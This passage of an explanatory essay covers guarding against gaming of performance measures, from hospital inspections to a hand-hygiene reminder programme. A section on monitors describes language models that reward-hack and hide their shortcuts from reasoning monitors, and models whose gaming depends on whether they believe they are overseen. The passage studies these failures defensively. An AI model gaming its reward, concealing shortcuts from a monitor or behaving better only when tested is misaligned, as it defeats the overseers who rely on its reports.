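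A reasonable compromise is to publish what counts as good practice and how the hospital checks it, and to conceal only when and where the checks happen. Nurses would then know the rules but not which shift an observer will visit.

### Surprise inspections

Hospital accreditation provides a real-world test of unannounced inspections. Surveyors visit a hospital to judge whether it meets accreditation standards, and a hospital that knows the date can prepare. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, switched to unannounced visits in 2006.

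*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a nationwide Danish trial that randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced surveys. The two groups met the performance indicators equally well. Hospitals may have done little to prepare, or the indicators may have covered things that a hospital can't fix in a few weeks. In either case, the trial doesn't support the idea that surprise surveys expose many hidden faults. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the protocol for an Australian study, notes that the Danish trial did not examine effects on safety culture, which could take longer to appear.

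An American study suggests that the inspectors' presence matters more than the surprise. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the Joint Commission's visits with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during the visits died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the others, a difference of about one patient in 550. In major teaching hospitals the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. The hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them about as long, so they do not seem to have reduced deaths by turning people away.

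The improvement during inspections did not seem to come from the things inspectors focus on, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers thought general vigilance might explain it. If so, the benefit is real, but inspectors see better care than patients usually get. A surprise visit prevents staff from preparing, but they can still change what they do once the inspectors arrive. A hygiene audit has the same weakness, so it needs at least one measure of what staff do when nobody is watching.

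### Rotating and retiring measures

People usually need time to learn how to game a measure. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, model a worker with two tasks and an employer whose performance measure depends more on one of them. At first nobody knows which. If the worker neglects a task and nobody notices, the worker learns which task is safe to neglect, but that knowledge becomes useless when the employer changes the measure.

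According to the model, replacing measures at random times, before anyone has learned to game them, could reduce gaming. Suppose it takes 12 hours to work out how to fool a badge system, and the trick then saves four hours every quarter. If the hospital has a 10% chance of changing the system at the end of each quarter, the trick will last nine quarters on average and save 36 hours, so it is worth finding. If the chance is 50%, the trick will last one quarter on average and save only four hours, which is less than the time it took to find.

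Replacing measures at random is best when people learn by cutting corners. If they learn mostly from ordinary experience, whether or not they cut corners, Li and colleagues find that replacing each measure after a fixed period can be better. A hospital that changes its measures every few months will also spend a lot on training and lose the ability to compare one year with the next.

Officials running a US job training programme revised its measures in response to gaming, without a plan. The government judged training centres partly on whether people had jobs when they finished, so the centres timed graduation dates to improve their results. The government then changed its rules on when to record employment. The economist Pascal Courty, who studied the programme with a colleague, describes a repeating cycle in which officials set a measure, local managers learned to game it, and officials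 revised it, possibly prompting new gaming. This is evidence that measures become less reliable as managers learn to game them, but it doesn't show that replacements stay reliable for long.

In health care, the case for rotating measures rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Chhabra proposes that any measure tied to payment should have a planned lifespan, regular reviews and a simple way to retire it, because people are reluctant to drop a measure that took years of research and negotiation to introduce, even after it has stopped working. Medicare did stop using pain scores to set hospital payments, which shows that retirement is possible. But a hospital with influence over the timetable could game rotation too, by asking to retire a measure just as its own results begin to look bad.

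### Weaker rewards

The simplest way to reduce gaming may be to reward it less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows that someone who uses scores to judge people who can manipulate them may do better by committing in advance to a rule that will look wrong once the scores arrive.

A hospital might want each ward's bonus to match its true hygiene as closely as possible. Suppose wards vary as much in their readiness to game as in their hygiene, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that the amount of gaming is proportional to the weight that the bonus gives to the score. If everything is measured from the average and each variance is 1, then:

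average squared error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first term is the cost of paying too little attention to real hygiene, and the second is the cost of rewarding gaming.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (the hospital ignores the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

If the hospital always made the best use of the scores it received, it would settle on a weight of about 0.68. It would do slightly better by committing to 0.59, but only if the wards believe it will keep to that weight. At 0.59 the wards game less, so the scores become more trustworthy, and the hospital will be tempted to raise the weight to about 0.74. Wards that expect this will game more from the start. Still, most of the benefit comes from avoiding a weight of 1, at which the bonus is no more accurate than if the hospital ignored the scores.

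Another way to weaken a reward is to pay only for reaching a standard. This removes the incentive to push a score to extremes, but it concentrates the temptation to game the score near the threshold, where New Zealand's emergency departments recorded so many stays of exactly six hours. It also gives people no reason to improve once they have reached the standard.

A hospital can also drop the reward and keep the measure as feedback. The handwashing cameras in Chelmsford gave feedback without rewards, and technique improved while the screens were on. The study had no comparison ward with rewards, so it can't show that leaving them out prevented gaming. It does show that people may respond to a score that has no consequences for them. But feedback alone may not influence staff who don't care about the score.

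### Independent measurement and human review

In New Zealand, hospital staff recorded the departure times that determined whether their own hospital met its target. An obvious response is to have someone else record the times. With AI, this means the company or team that trains the software should not also choose the test, collect the data and announce the result.

The support for independent audits comes from argument and from cases like the separate audit on the English ward. An independent team costs money and knows less about the ward. It can also have interests of its own, as the Blue Cross insurers do when they audit hospitals. Manheim also warns that managers or regulators who are judged on the results may be tempted to cheat. An auditor's pay should therefore not depend on the findings, and the programme's managers should not decide whether to renew the auditor's contract.

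Human reviewers can also catch problems that nobody thought to measure. Employers already rely heavily on judgement. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives* (2022), a paper on teachers' pay, reports that 85% of full-time employees in the United States have at least one part of their pay influenced by managers.

Judgement can also be gamed, for example by flattering the boss or looking busy. In a review of medical records, notes may be written to please the reviewer. Reviewers should therefore choose cases at random after the work is finished, without knowing which ward or software version handled them, and check the notes against outside evidence. This takes expert time that could go to patients.

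### Why a monitor must not become a target

A hospital with a good gaming detector may want to train its software to avoid triggering it, but this can make the detector useless. Suppose a model games its score in 100 cases a month and a monitor catches 80 of them. The developers add a penalty for each flagged case, and flags fall to 20, but the model may still be gaming its score in ways the monitor misses.

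| Situation | Cases of gaming | Share the monitor catches | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The model games less | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| The model games in ways the monitor misses | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The penalty rewards both of the last two outcomes equally, and the number of flags cannot tell the hospital which one it got.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally penalized this reasoning when the model took shortcuts. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

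*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Answer features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the model was probably taking more shortcuts while mentioning them less. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the scorer the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore likely caused the drop in mentions.

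If shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who watched only for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run did not involve medical software, and a simple program that schedules reminders has no written reasoning to hide. But the same logic applies to any check. If a hospital penalises wards when gel use doesn't match their badge scores, staff can make the two match by cleaning their hands more often or by pouring gel down the sink.

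Developers can also train against a monitor without meaning to, because repeated testing and adjustment can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose they build 20 versions of a model, all of which game the score, and the monitor misses the gaming in any one version 5% of the time. The chance that at least one version will pass is 64%, and they'll install one that does.

A monitor can lose its value even without training. *Why do models task game* found that whether one language model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gamed a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight and the grader's capability. Such a model might behave better in a test it recognises than in ordinary use, so a hospital should check ordinary cases as well as test cases.

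A hospital should act on what a monitor finds. It can switch off the software, investigate, and correct the reward or the sensor. It should not feed the monitor's findings back into training. After a repair, it should test the software on fresh cases.

### A hand hygiene programme with checks

The following design is for a hypothetical hospital that wants software to decide when staff badges should remind people to clean their hands. Nobody has tested the whole design, though some of its parts appear in the studies above.

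| Part of the programme | Choice |
|---|---|
| True goal | Fewer infections |
| Measure pursued | Recorded hand cleanings as a share of entries to and exits from patients' rooms |
| Measures withheld | Observers' counts, the weight of soap and gel used, and infections |
| Balancing measures | Complaints of sore skin, and reminders per person per shift |
| Rewards for staff | None (each ward sees its own total) |
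| Who measures | The infection control team, which does not report to the programme's managers |

Before the launch, the hospital asks some nurses to try to fool the badges, and fixes the weaknesses they find where it can. Manheim calls this kind of exercise "pre-gaming". The hospital also tells all staff which measures it collects and why. It keeps only the times and places of the observers' visits secret.

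As in Oralytics, the software makes some of its decisions at random and gets credit whether or not it sent a reminder. Here, it gets one point for every recorded hand cleaning. It therefore gains nothing by reminding people who were about to clean their hands anyway.

Every quarter, observers visit randomly chosen wards at random times and check 430 badge-recorded cleanings. Suppose tests before the launch showed that 5% of recorded cleanings are false because of ordinary sensor errors. The hospital sets its alarm at 35 false cleanings, or about 8% of the sample. If the true rate is still 5%, the alarm will go off less than 1% of the time. If gaming has pushed the rate to 10%, it will go off about 90% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent, and the hospital would need a larger sample if errors came in clusters.

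Staff may behave better when observed, so the hospital also weighs its soap and gel. If 1,000 recorded cleanings normally use 1.5 litres, and a fifth of them are now dabs of gel on a badge instead of hand cleaning, the 1,000 records will correspond to only about 1.2 litres. Someone could still waste gel to hide this, but few people would bother with no reward at stake.

The hospital writes its stopping rules before it starts:

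- If the audit alarm goes off, or if soap and gel use per recorded cleaning falls by more than 15% for two months, the software stops learning and sends reminders at random until the infection control team has found the cause.
- If complaints of sore skin double, the reminders stop until the hospital has dealt with the problem.
- If, after a year, observers find no more hand cleaning in shifts when the software chose the reminders than in shifts when it sent them at random, the hospital gives up the software.

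To apply the last rule, the hospital must run both kinds of shift throughout the year, in random order. In the earlier example, a well-aimed set of reminders produced cleaning on 70% of occasions and a random set on 64%. Observers would need to see about 960 occasions in each kind of shift for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate of activity in the Jerusalem intensive care unit, the quarterly audits would take about 156 hours a year, roughly a tenth of a full-time job, and would cover almost 2,200 occasions, so the same visits could also be used for this comparison. A quieter ward would need more hours.

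The stopping rules exclude infections because the count is too noisy to justify a decision within a year. The hospital reviews infection counts after three years but investigates any large rise immediately.

An alarm could come from a faulty batch of badges rather than cheating, and a programme that began by accusing nurses would give them good reason to distrust it. The audit itself becomes a target if the hospital adjusts the software after every bad result until the results improve. After two such adjustments, the hospital should switch to a different check, such as reviewing video from a sample of rooms.

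### What accreditors and the law require

Accreditors already conceal the timing of inspections. The Joint Commission makes unannounced visits, and *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that Australia now requires short-notice assessments for all public and private hospitals, with perhaps 48 hours' warning. These inspections cover the hospital as a whole rather than its AI.

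American accreditation guidance on AI is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, advised hospitals to keep monitoring AI tools after installing them and to share reports of safety problems confidentially. The European Union's AI Act will make monitoring mandatory for high-risk systems, though these duties do not yet apply. Companies that make such systems will have to track their performance for as long as they are in use, and organisations that use them will have to monitor them and keep their logs. High-risk systems include software that evaluates workers, so the law would probably cover badges that score individual nurses.

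The guidance and the Act both focus on whether a system stays safe and works as intended. Neither includes a specific instruction to withhold a measure from the people and software being scored, so a hospital could follow both carefully and still have a hygiene score that rose through gaming.
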